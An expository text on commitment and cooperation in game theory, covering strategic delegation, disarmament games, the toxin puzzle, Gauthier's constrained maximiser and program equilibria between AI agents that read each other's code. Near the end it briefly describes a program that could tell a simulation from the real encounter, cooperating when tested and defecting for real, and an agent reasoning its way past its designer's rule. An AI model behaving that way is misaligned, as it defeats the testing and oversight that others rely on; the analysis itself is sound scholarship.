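A principal can also commit by openly giving its agent a goal that differs from the principal's own, which economists call strategic delegation. Rivals then adjust to how an agent with that goal will behave.

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd) shows how company owners can commit in advance through their managers' pay. Suppose two firms sell a product whose price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 40 to make. If the owners run the firms themselves, each produces 20 units and earns 400. If one owner instead hires a manager whose pay is based on revenue minus 62.5% of costs, the manager treats each unit as costing 25 and so produces 30. The rival cuts back to 15 because the extra output lowers the price. The first firm earns 450 and the rival 225, the same profits as a Stackelberg leader and follower.

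When both owners delegate, each has the manager count 70% of costs. Each firm then produces 24 units and earns 288, which is less than the 400 it would earn if neither owner had a manager. But an owner who went back to running the firm personally while the other kept a manager would earn only 256, so commitment has given the owners a new Prisoner's Dilemma. Merzoni (2008) describes the general pattern in *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate*, where a player always benefits from being the only one to delegate, but all players may lose when everyone does.

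Other incentives lead to cooperation. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) uses what Merzoni calls target contracts, which stop increasing the agent's reward once the principal's payoff reaches a chosen level. Suppose two firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma each reward their agent in proportion to the firm's payoff, up to 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. An agent facing a cooperator then gets the same reward whether it cooperates or defects, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium between the agents. If firm A removes the cap, its agent will defect. Firm B's agent knows this and defects as well, so A's payoff drops from 3 to 1.

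A selfish rival can exploit an agent that is prosocial enough to cooperate with everybody. The cap protects the firm better because a capped agent has no reason to cooperate with a selfish agent, and the rival knows this.

However, the capped agent is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other agent cooperates, and strictly prefers defecting when the other defects, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium between two capped agents. Fershtman and colleagues claim a stronger general result, that when everyone knows the contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the *unique* subgame-perfect equilibrium (an equilibrium where every player's plan remains a best response at each later stage). Kalai and colleagues more cautiously say the theorem shows that certain outcomes can occur in an equilibrium. Merzoni adds that the theorem would not hold if the agents also needed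 an incentive to work hard, because a target contract pays the same for many different acts.

Richer contracts again allow too many equilibria. *Equilibrium and Renegotiation in Delegation Games* (Polo and Tedeschi) proves that delegation can support every individually rational outcome, including inefficient ones. This is because an equilibrium restricts only how each agent would respond to small changes in the other's behaviour, and a principal who can write any contract can choose those responses to support almost any outcome.

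Delegation also works only if the principal cannot secretly undo it. When both managers produce 24 units, an owner who secretly tells the manager to maximise profit would cut the firm's output to 18 and earn 324 instead of 288. A rival that expects this will ignore the original contract. A firm that can retrain its AI agent after announcing the agent's goals has the same problem. Polo and Tedeschi show that the commitment can survive if secret side payments waste even a little money, because the principal can then design the original contract so that changing it is never worth the cost.

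### Disarming in steps

In the games discussed so far, each player commits once. In *Disarmament Games* (Deng and Conitzer, 2017), two players take turns giving up options, and each can check the other's last step before taking its own. When one of them stops, they play the game with the options that remain.

With the payoff table used here, giving up whole acts does not lead to cooperation. If A gives up defecting, B has no reason to do the same, because B can defect and get 4. A expects this, so it keeps the option to defect.

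Adding a bad option can lead to cooperation. Deng and Conitzer give each player a third act called Painful, which earns its user 0.5 against a defector and 0 otherwise. Player A first gives up Defect. If B keeps Defect and plays it, A's best reply is Painful, and both get 0.5. If B gives up Defect too, cooperating is the best remaining act for both, and each gets 3, so B gives it up. Without Painful, A could only cooperate after giving up Defect, and B would defect and get 4.

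Players can also disarm gradually without a third act, by lowering the maximum probability with which they may defect. Every player will defect as often as its cap allows. If your cap is *p* and the other player's is *q*, your expected payoff is 3 + *p* − 3*q*, so cutting your own cap costs you a third of what an equal cut by the other player brings you. Suppose the players take turns halving their caps, starting from 1:

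| | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 1 | 1 |
| **A halves its cap** | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| **B halves its cap** | 2 | 2 |
| **A halves its cap again** | 1.75 | 2.75 |
| **B halves its cap again** | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The payoffs approach 3 each. But if the players know which step is the last, whoever is due to take it will refuse, because the other player won't make a cut in return. Disarmament then fails at each earlier step for the same reason, as cooperation does in a repeated game with a known last round.

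Deng and Conitzer avoid this by ending the process at random, with probability δ after each step. A cut by A is then worthwhile if the chance of a reply is at least one third, so δ can be at most 2/3. B has less reason to continue, because it has already benefited from A's latest cut and the next one will be smaller. If each step multiplies the cap by *k*, B continues only if *k* is at least 1/(3(1 − δ)). When δ is 0.1, this minimum is about 0.37, so halving the caps works, but cutting them to a quarter in one step would tempt B to stop.

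Deng and Conitzer suggest two ways to make sense of committing to a probability. An agent could tie an act to an unrelated event, such as by making the act impossible on cloudy days, or the probability could be read as a share of resources. Conitzer and Oesterheld think such commitments suit AI agents better than people, because developers could take turns adding lines of code that rule out certain mixtures of acts.

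Countries that disarm usually give up weapons, not strategies. *Disarmament Games with Resources* (Deng and Conitzer, 2018) shows why the order matters. In one example, two players each have two weapons. Using either weapon lowers the opponent's payoff by 2, but only one also raises the user's payoff by 1. Without disarmament, both players use this profitable weapon and each gets −1. They can each get 0 by disarming in stages. The first player gives up its profitable weapon but keeps the other as a deterrent. The second player then gives up both of its weapons, because if it kept them, the first would use the deterrent and the second would get −1 at best. Finally, the first player gives up the deterrent, which it no longer needs.

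All these games also have an equilibrium in which nobody disarms. Deng and Conitzer think it reasonable to expect players to choose a better one if somebody can identify it. That can be difficult for whole acts or whole weapons, because deciding whether any schedule leads to a given outcome is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. For gradual caps on probabilities, they give an efficient algorithm that can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, any feasible payoffs above what the players could secure for themselves.

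## Is it rational to act on a cooperative disposition when the moment comes?

The commitments that made cooperation possible in a single meeting all relied on something besides the agent's own resolve, such as a lawyer, a contract or a penalty. An agent that could decide beforehand to cooperate, and then do it, would need none of these. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, showed why this is difficult.

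A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention at midnight. If you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, and you are free to change your mind about drinking the toxin once you have it.

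In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you are offered a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You would gladly accept the illness for the money. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't affect that. You therefore expect not to drink, and if you already plan to change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink. Kavka explains that intentions are dispositions to act that rest on reasons for the act itself. The money is a reason to have the intention but not a reason to drink, so you can't form the intention for the money, just as you can't believe something because you would be rewarded for believing it.

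The Prisoner's Dilemma raises the same puzzle if the other agent can read your intentions and cooperates only with agents that mean to cooperate. Intending to cooperate then gets you 3 instead of 1. But once the other agent has decided to cooperate, defecting gets you 4 instead of 3.

### Ropes and resolve

An obvious remedy is to commit yourself in advance. In Kavka's story, your son suggests signing an agreement that gives all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. But your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention.

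The son proposes precommitment, which means binding your own later choice because you expect to choose differently when the time comes. The economist Robert Strotz introduced the idea in 1956 for people whose preferences change over time. Suppose you value anything you have to wait for at half its worth, however long the wait. Today you would rather have $15 in eleven days than $10 in ten, because they are worth $7.50 and $5 to you now. On the tenth day you can have the $10 at once, while the $15 is still worth only $7.50 to you, so you take the $10. If you foresee this, you might pay somebody to keep the $10 out of your reach. Strotz compared such people to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. Jon Elster built a general theory on the same story in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), treating self-binding as the way people with weak wills achieve rationality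 indirectly.

The toxin puzzle involves neither changing preferences nor a weak will. You want money and good health just as much the next afternoon as you did at midnight. The receiver in the trust game also prefers more money to less throughout, but by the time it chooses, the sender has already paid. Some philosophers have concluded that a rational agent shouldn't need to bind itself in advance in these cases. They argue that if carrying out a plan is part of what makes you better off, reason alone should be enough to make you carry it out. David Gauthier made the best-known attempt to prove this in *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

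### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

Gauthier wanted to answer the Fool in Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who accepts that people make agreements but asks why he should keep one when breaking it would benefit him. Hobbes's answer was that a sovereign would punish people for breaking their word. Gauthier thought people could come to keep agreements through rational calculation alone, as Uzan-Milofsky (2006) explains in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*.

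David Gauthier compared two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected payoff for itself, so it keeps an agreement only when no other action has a higher expected payoff. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with others who will do the same, even if it would gain more by breaking them.

The full definition, which Mintoff (1993) quotes in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, first limits the joint plans a constrained maximiser will consider. A plan qualifies only if, when everyone follows it, she does at least as well as she would if everyone pursued their own interests separately, and gets close to a fair share of the gains. Gauthier measured fairness by what each party gives up. Each party starts by claiming the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal, and the fair plan makes the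 largest proportional concession from these claims as small as possible.

In the table of payoffs for the two firms, each can claim at most about 3.67, which is what A gets in the lopsided lottery that the folk theorem allows. Without a deal, each gets 1. Under mutual cooperation each firm gets 3, so it gives up 0.67 of a possible gain of 2.67, or a quarter. In the lottery, A gives up nothing and B gives up its entire gain, so a constrained maximiser in B's position would refuse it.

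By definition, she acts on an acceptable plan only if, given how likely she thinks the other agent is to cooperate, cooperating gives her a higher expected payoff than she would get if nobody cooperated. Mutual defection would give her 1, and cooperating gives her an expected 3*x* if the other agent cooperates with probability *x*, so she cooperates when *x* exceeds 1/3. At *x* = 0.5 she cooperates for an expected 1.5, even though defecting would give her an expected 2.5. If she expects the other agent to defect, she defects too. A known last round, which makes cooperation between selfish agents unravel, therefore need not stop two constrained maximisers from cooperating.

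Gauthier's simplest argument for becoming a constrained maximiser assumes that dispositions are transparent, so everybody can see who is one. A straightforward maximiser then gets 1 from every encounter, because nobody will cooperate with it. A constrained maximiser gets 3 from others of its kind and 1 from everybody else. It averages 2 if half the population are constrained maximisers and 1.2 if a tenth are, so it does better than a straightforward maximiser as long as there are others of its kind to meet.

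Mintoff points out a gap in this argument that several critics, including the philosopher Holly Smith, had already noticed. Two constrained maximisers, like two agents bound to match each other's acts, may both cooperate or both defect, because each cooperates only if she expects the other to. Defining a constrained maximiser as someone who cooperates with constrained maximisers would close the gap, but that definition would be circular.

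Richmond Campbell proposed avoiding this circle by defining a constrained maximiser as someone who is ready to return cooperation when she moves second in a Prisoner's Dilemma played in turns. In the simultaneous game, she cooperates with agents who are also ready to return cooperation in the turn-based game. The second mover has already seen the first move, so whether she returns cooperation doesn't depend on what anyone expects. The lawyers in the divorce example avoid the circle similarly, by responding to the other side's choice of lawyer and not to what that lawyer will do.

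### When agents misjudge each other

Real agents are not transparent, so Gauthier gave a second argument that assumes only that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but are sometimes wrong.

An agent's payoff, scaled from 0 to 1, is 0 for cooperating with a defector, *u*′ for mutual defection, *u*″ for mutual cooperation and 1 for defecting against a cooperator. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, and *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and is exploited as a result.

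Everybody starts from *u*′. A constrained maximiser gains *u*″ − *u*′ when she cooperates with one of her own kind and loses *u*′ when a straightforward maximiser exploits her. Her expected payoff is *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u*′ whenever it exploits somebody, so it expects *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′). The constrained disposition pays better when

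*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′/(*r*(*u*″ − *u*′))

With payoffs of *u*′ = 1/4 and *u*″ = 3/4, the right-hand side reduces to 1 + 1/(2*r*). If half the population are constrained maximisers, *p* must be more than twice *q*. If only a tenth are, *p* must be more than six times *q*, because constrained maximisers then meet fewer partners and more exploiters. Even when nearly everyone is a constrained maximiser, *p* must be more than one and a half times *q*, because a straightforward maximiser then has many constrained maximisers to exploit.

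The formula leaves out encounters in which only one of two constrained maximisers recognises the other, so that one cooperates and the other defects by mistake. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, added these encounters to the argument. If they are included with the payoffs used here, and each agent independently judges the other's disposition correctly with probability *a*, the constrained disposition does better when *a*/(1 − *a*) exceeds 1 + 1/(2*r*). Agents must therefore be right more than two thirds of the time when *r* is a half, and more than about 86% of the time when *r* is a tenth.

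A more serious objection concerns *r*. Mintoff argues that Gauthier treats other agents' dispositions as fixed when an agent chooses its own, but treats their acts as responsive when the agent chooses whether to cooperate. If the other agents are rational, they are choosing dispositions too. Franssen concludes that Gauthier's argument may hold only for a single newcomer to a population of simple rule-followers. Mintoff notes that Gauthier called the choice of disposition a mere device for showing which disposition is best to have. But working out which is best still requires an assumption about other agents' dispositions.

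The assumption matters because a population of straightforward maximisers can sustain itself. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.1, constrained maximisers do better only when they make up more than one sixteenth of the population. Below that level, adopting the disposition leaves an agent worse off.

### From a good disposition to a rational act

MacIntosh's outline in *Two Gauthiers?* shows that, even if the constrained disposition pays, Gauthier's argument still needs the step from "it is rational to acquire the disposition" to "it is rational to act on it". Most of the dispute is about this step.

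Suppose a constrained maximiser knows that the other agent will cooperate because it has recognised her disposition. She would now get 4 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. Gauthier replied that an agent who would defect here was never a constrained maximiser and so would never have received the offer of cooperation. That is true, but it explains why the disposition is valuable and leaves open what reason she has to cooperate now.

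Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it. In his example, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a short time, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational, even though it may save his family. Parfit called this rational irrationality. It seems to undermine Gauthier's argument, which needs an act to be rational if it follows from a disposition that was rational to acquire. If a drug that made you cooperate would raise your payoff by 2, you should take it, but that doesn't show that cooperating is rational.

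Smith also denied that an act must be rational if it comes from a rational disposition. The game theorist Ken Binmore objected instead to the assumption that players can commit themselves to a disposition and that others can see they have done so, which he called a fallacy. On his view, players with these powers are playing a larger game than the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, with commitment as one of the moves, so we learn nothing new about the original game from Gauthier's result.

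Causal decision theorists have a general reason for separating good plans from rational acts. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, explains it with a version of Newcomb's problem. One box is visibly empty, and another contains $100 if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box. After choosing one box or both, but before the second box is opened, you must bet on whether the prediction was correct. Betting that it was correct wins you $25 or loses you $75, and betting that it was wrong wins you $75 or loses you $25.

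| | Predicted to take one box | Predicted to take both |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box, bet it was correct** | $125 | −$75 |
| **Take one box, bet it was wrong** | $75 | $75 |
| **Take both boxes, bet it was correct** | $25 | $25 |
| **Take both boxes, bet it was wrong** | $175 | −$25 |

When the time comes to bet, you are nearly sure that the predictor was right, so you bet that it was. Knowing that you will bet this way, you do well to take one box if you think the predictor expected you to. But the plan in the bottom row would have paid $50 more whatever the prediction was. Ahmed uses this case against CDT because the usual argument for taking both boxes also relies on a sure gain.

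The post replies that you control only the choice in front of you, and that your later acts are like another person's. When two people defect against each other, each may have done as well as they could, although they would have done better if both had cooperated. If you can't choose a whole plan, it makes no sense to assess your act as if you could.

### Resolute choice and Gauthier's later view

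Edward McClennen defended the opposite position, most fully in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He distinguished three kinds of agent by how they handle plans they will later be tempted to abandon. A myopic agent doesn't look ahead, so it adopts plans that it later abandons. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will do later and considers only plans it will carry out, binding itself in advance when that is worthwhile. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and then follows it because it is the plan.

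McClennen's argument was practical. Suppose a binding contract to return $15 costs the receiver in the trust game $3. A sophisticated receiver buys the contract and ends up with $12. If the sender can recognise a resolute receiver, that receiver returns the $15 without a contract and ends up with $15. Both receivers have the same tastes and information, and McClennen thought it strange to call the poorer one more rational when only its way of reasoning made it poorer.

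Philosophers have applied similar reasoning to the toxin puzzle. *On the Rationalist Solution to Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) examines the proposal that you can intend to drink the toxin if drinking it is rational. This would let you earn the million without hypnosis or hiring a hitman, but someone still has to show that drinking is rational. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action. The resulting action was irrational, and he concluded that a rational player couldn't use it.

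Kavka allowed one exception. Promising yourself that you will drink the toxin could work if you were one of those "strange people" who never release themselves from such a promise. A resolute agent is such a person, so Kavka and McClennen can agree that it would get the money. They disagree about whether drinking the toxin the next afternoon is a mistake.

Gauthier later moved towards McClennen's position. Uzan-Milofsky reports that Gauthier had abandoned several key points of his theory by 1993, and replaced the language of maximisation with a resolute mode of deliberation. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier proposed that you should carry out a plan as long as you are doing better than if you had never adopted it. By this test, someone who has been paid a million dollars should drink the toxin. An agent whose partner is cooperating should also cooperate, because it gets 3 by doing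 so and would have got 1 without the plan.

The test has a different result for threats. If you threaten a costly retaliation and your opponent attacks anyway, retaliating leaves you worse off than if you had never made the threat, so you should not retaliate. In 1984 Gauthier had argued that retaliating could be rational because the intention to retaliate had been rational. Under the later test, an act is not always rational just because it follows from a disposition worth having. By 2013 he had given up the account of cooperation as constrained maximisation.

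Uzan-Milofsky thinks the revised theory still fails. In her view, people whose own interest conflicts with the mutual interest will naturally follow their own, and an overall calculation won't change that. She also argues that Gauthier's idea of a "fully rational" agent already contains the impartial morality he meant to derive.

The test also relies on comparing keeping the plan with never having made it, although neither the toxin drinker nor the cooperating agent can go back and not make it. When they act, their only alternative is to break the plan, which would leave them better off. Gauthier's critics think that only the available alternatives matter. They already accept that resolute agents end up richer, so pointing this out will not persuade them.

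### Danielson's programs

Peter Danielson took a more experimental approach in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He wrote dispositions as computer programs and entered them in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. The programs could communicate, test one another's principles and copy them. The moral programs outperformed the amoral ones, and Danielson agreed with Gauthier and McClennen that moral constraint can be rational.

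Among the players were an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector and two discriminating types. A conditional cooperator cooperates with any player that will cooperate with it, much as Gauthier's constrained maximiser does. A reciprocal cooperator is more demanding. It cooperates only if that is what it takes to get the other player's cooperation, so it defects against a player that would cooperate anyway. With the payoffs used here, the definitions give the program in each row these payoffs:

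| | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Defector** | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Conditional cooperator** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Reciprocal cooperator** | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator does at least as well as every other program in every column. Danielson preferred it to the conditional cooperator because it gains an extra 1 by exploiting unconditional cooperators. This is awkward for Gauthier, who had compared only two dispositions. If a disposition is rational because it benefits the agent who has it, the same reasoning favours one that exploits the innocent, a problem Danielson takes up in a chapter titled "A Moral Monster?".

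Reciprocal cooperators also protect a population from invasion by defectors. When conditional and unconditional cooperators meet, everyone gets 3, so nothing stops the unconditional ones from becoming more common. Once they make up more than two thirds of the population, a lone defector gets more than 3 on average and can spread. Among reciprocal cooperators, an unconditional cooperator gets 0 and disappears before defectors can exploit it.

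Philipps (1994), in *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, used the same types, conditional and reciprocal cooperators, in simulations where the Prisoner's Dilemma represented a contract. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, later noted that a wide variety of reciprocal strategies can survive evolutionary pressure, so evolutionary success does not single out the strategy he favoured.

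The programs must also determine how their opponents would respond. If two discriminating programs do this by simulating each other, the simulations may never end. Programs that rely on mathematical proofs instead can avoid this problem.

### When a designer installs the disposition

The dispute looks different to someone building an agent. A designer writes the program that later acts, so it doesn't have to form an intention that it has no reason to carry out. Its role is like that of the hypnotist, which the contract in Kavka's story ruled out. Parfit's objection doesn't count against installing a cooperative disposition, since he agreed that taking the drug was rational. If other agents can recognise the disposition well enough, the designer expects to gain by installing it, whether or not the agent's later act counts as rational.

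The argument from control also doesn't apply to a designer. A person can control only one stage of a two-stage plan at a time, but a designer who installs both stages at once controls the whole plan, so it is right to judge the plan as a whole. Uzan-Milofsky's objections to Gauthier matter less here too, because a designer need not rely on what comes naturally to people and can build in a standard of fairness without deriving it from self-interest.

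However, the designer escapes this problem only if it gives up the power to override its agent. If firm A can still override its agent once B's agent has settled on cooperating, A is in the same position as the person holding the vial. A rival that expects this will not trust the agent, as with the managers' contracts that owners could secretly change. Elster made a related point in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). He partly withdrew his earlier account of constitutions as self-binding because the people who write them often mean to bind others. Likewise, a designer can bind its agent without binding itself.

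A capable agent can also face this puzzle itself because, unlike a simple program, it can question its rule and might work out that defecting would serve its designer better this time. If it treats the rule as advice to follow when useful, it will reason like a straightforward maximiser. The designer can forbid it to reconsider, or give it a way of reasoning that supports the rule, such as functional or updateless decision theory. The experiment that pushed Kimi K2.6 towards endorsing causal decision theory suggests that later training could still undo either measure.

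The best choice for a designer also depends on what other designers choose. If almost everyone else releases straightforward maximisers and agents sometimes misjudge each other, the first designer to release a constrained maximiser loses money on average. If agents never misjudge each other, that designer loses nothing, and gains as soon as a second designer releases one too.

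## What can agents achieve when they read each other's programs?

A constrained maximiser does well only if other agents can tell that it is one. People can at best judge each other's characters, but a program can read another program's code before it acts. When agents can read each other's code, a designer's choice of program also influences what the other side's agent will do.

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe how AI agents could come to read each other's programs. Two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value work on global warming at 2 units per dollar, but each values cleaning the streets of its own town at 3. Each fund gets 40,000 units if both give to global warming and 30,000 if both clean their own streets. A fund that cleans its streets while the other gives to global warming gets 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000, so the funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma.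 If AI systems manage the money, donors may insist on seeing the code, and then each system can read the other's code too.

### Submitting programs instead of acts

A program game builds on an ordinary game, such as the one between the two firms. Each player's program takes the text of the other's program as input and returns an act. Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988) and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) studied such games before Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004.

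When program *p* reads program *q*, it returns an act, *p*(*q*). If firm A submits *p* and firm B submits *q*, their agents perform *p*(*q*) and *q*(*p*), and the firms get the payoffs listed in the payoff table for those two acts. A's payoff is *U*(*p*, *q*). The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if *U*(*p*, *q*) is at least as high as *U*(*p*′, *q*) for every program *p*′ that A could have submitted, and the same is true for B. A program equilibrium is therefore a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs.

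The definition works only if every program stops and returns an act, so theorists allow only programs that halt when run against each other. Programmers also know how to write a program that refers to its own text.

Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium of the original game in which no player randomizes is also an equilibrium of the program game. The program game also has new equilibria. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem much like the one for commitment devices, so the new equilibria include lopsided deals as well as fair ones.

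### Cooperating only with an identical program

The simplest cooperative program is the one that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against everything else. Researchers call it CliqueBot.

Suppose both firms submit CliqueBot. The texts match, so both agents cooperate and each firm gets 3. If A instead submits any program with a different text, however sophisticated, B's agent defects, and A gets 1 if its own agent defects or 0 if it cooperates. Both are less than 3, so A does not gain by switching. The same is true for B, so the pair is an equilibrium.

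That is also the program's weakness, because if an engineer at firm B adds a single space, both comparisons fail, both agents defect, and each firm gets 1 although both designers wanted to cooperate. CliqueBot can also be written in many ways, and each version cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so the designers have to agree on the whole text beforehand. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the two funds could hardly do this, because each fund's system may need code specific to the causes it supports.

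A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. No method can predict what every possible program will do, but a program can look for evidence about a particular opponent, either by proving something about it or by running it.

### Cooperating only with a proof

Patrick LaVictoire and five co-authors developed the first approach in a paper that grew out of an April 2013 workshop. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) study a version they call DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which a real computer could in principle run.

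DUPOC works within a formal system, which is a set of axioms and rules so precise that a machine can check every step of a proof. It searches all strings of up to *k* characters for a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, as long as *k* is large enough for DUPOC to find the short proof that the program will cooperate. If the formal system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, there is no such proof for a program that always defects, so DUPOC defects. Soundness also guarantees that no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because DUPOC cooperates only when it has proved that the other program will cooperate too.

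When DUPOC meets another DUPOC, both programs cooperate if *k* is large enough, but this outcome is much harder to see. The first cooperates only if it can prove that the second cooperates, which depends on whether the second can prove that the first cooperates, and so on. It looks as though the proof would have to be infinitely long, in which case both searches would fail and both programs would defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics to predict the outcome, giving them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups, and about 95% predicted defection.

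### Löb's theorem

The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. A formal system can contain statements about its own proofs, because a proof is a string of characters and each string can be encoded as a number. Löb's theorem says that if the system can prove "if there is a proof of C, then C is true", it can also prove C.

Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, because the proof shows that the other program cooperates. The formal system can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove C, so both programs find a proof of C and cooperate.

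This may look like getting something for nothing, so it helps to see where the proof of C comes from. Löb's argument uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians have a general method for constructing. Call it L. It states: "If there is a proof of L, then both programs cooperate." The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose there is a proof of L. The system has then proved that a proof of L leads to cooperation. It can also check the proof of L, and so prove that such a proof exists. From these two facts it can prove that both programs cooperate.
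2. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they will find it and cooperate.
3. Together, steps 1 and 2 show that if there is a proof of L, both programs cooperate. But that is what L states, so L is now proved.
4. Since there is a proof of L, both programs cooperate.

L refers to itself in a single line, so nobody has to write out the endless chain of proofs about proofs. Only step 2 depends on what the programs do, and it would fail for two programs that always defect, since no proof could make them cooperate. The same argument can't show that two DUPOCs defect, because neither searches for a proof of defection.

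Critch and colleagues compare this to a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan about a cure that works only if the patient believes in it. A patient who knows this and reasons as the formal system does will come to believe in the cure and recover.

### Proofs of limited length

LaVictoire and his co-authors let the programs search proofs of any length, which no computer can do. With a limit of *k* characters, the proof might exist but be too long to find. If *k* is 10, for example, no useful proof fits, so DUPOC defects even against a program that always cooperates.

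Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for limited searches in 2019. The proof that the two programs cooperate has to include the number *k*, but writing a billion takes only ten digits. As *k* grows, the proof therefore lengthens much more slowly than the limit and eventually fits within it. The theorem shows that two DUPOCs cooperate whenever *k* is above some threshold, but not how high the threshold is.

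Two DUPOCs with a large enough *k* are in equilibrium, and each firm gets 3. If A replaces its program with one that defects against DUPOC, B's DUPOC defects as well and A gets 1. If A's new program cooperates, A gets at most 3. Unlike two CliqueBots, two DUPOCs can cooperate even if their texts or programming languages differ. DUPOC also cooperates with a broad class of other programs that reward cooperation they can verify.

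But DUPOC cooperates only if it can verify that its opponent will cooperate. If the opponent's code is tangled, DUPOC may not find a proof in time and may defect even though the opponent cooperates. Critch and colleagues count this as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to write programs that others can understand.

The proof search is a practical obstacle because going through every string in alphabetical order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the programs tried the right proof first, they would finish in a fraction of a second, and Critch and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs with a well-guided search. Duclaux and colleagues still call the full search computationally impractical, and they prove what such programs do instead of running them.

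### Running the other program

If the other agent is a large neural network, it may be impossible to prove anything about what it will do. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives this as a reason to simulate the other agent instead, which requires only the ability to run it. But as with Danielson's programs, two programs that each begin by running the other will never finish.

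*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) uses chance to keep programs that simulate each other from looping forever. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program, gives that program its own text to read, and copies whatever the opponent does.

When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations in which every run, including its own, has a probability ε of being the last. The chance that the chain goes on for more than *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the programs halt with probability 1. At ε = 0.01, the average chain has 100 runs. The last program in the chain cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. The two programs therefore always cooperate, however small ε is.

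Suppose firm B submits this program and firm A submits one that defects. Under the payoff table, A gains 1 by defecting, whatever B's agent does. But with probability 1 − ε, B's agent runs A's program and copies its defection, which lowers A's payoff by 3. Defecting therefore changes A's expected payoff by 1 − 3(1 − ε), which is negative whenever ε is below 2/3. Defecting only some of the time scales the gain and the loss equally, so it doesn't help either. At ε = 0.01, a program that always defects gets 1.03 on average, instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

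Against a program that always defects, the simulating program gets 0 when it cooperates blindly and 1 otherwise, so it averages 1 − ε. A smaller ε raises this average but makes the simulations longer.

Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and then copies the opponent's previous move. The simulations take the place of earlier rounds. The chance of another simulation, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor in repeated play, so the condition on ε matches the one for repeated play, where cooperation required a discount factor of at least 1/3.

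The argument assumes that A's program cannot tell a simulation from the real encounter. In the model it can't, because it reads the same text in both. If it could, it would cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real encounter and get 4.

Simulation also makes the equilibrium less fragile, because the simulating program treats programs that behave alike the same way, however they are written. If one firm submits the simulating program and the other submits a proof-based one, the two programs still cooperate, and neither firm gains by switching.

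### Games with three players

With three players, each program has two opponents to simulate, and each of those has two of its own. Each simulation therefore starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. When ε is below ½, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end.

Cooper and colleagues give an example where it isn't enough for a program to simulate one randomly chosen opponent. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which adds 3 to every player's payoff, or defect, which adds 8 to only the defector's. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6.

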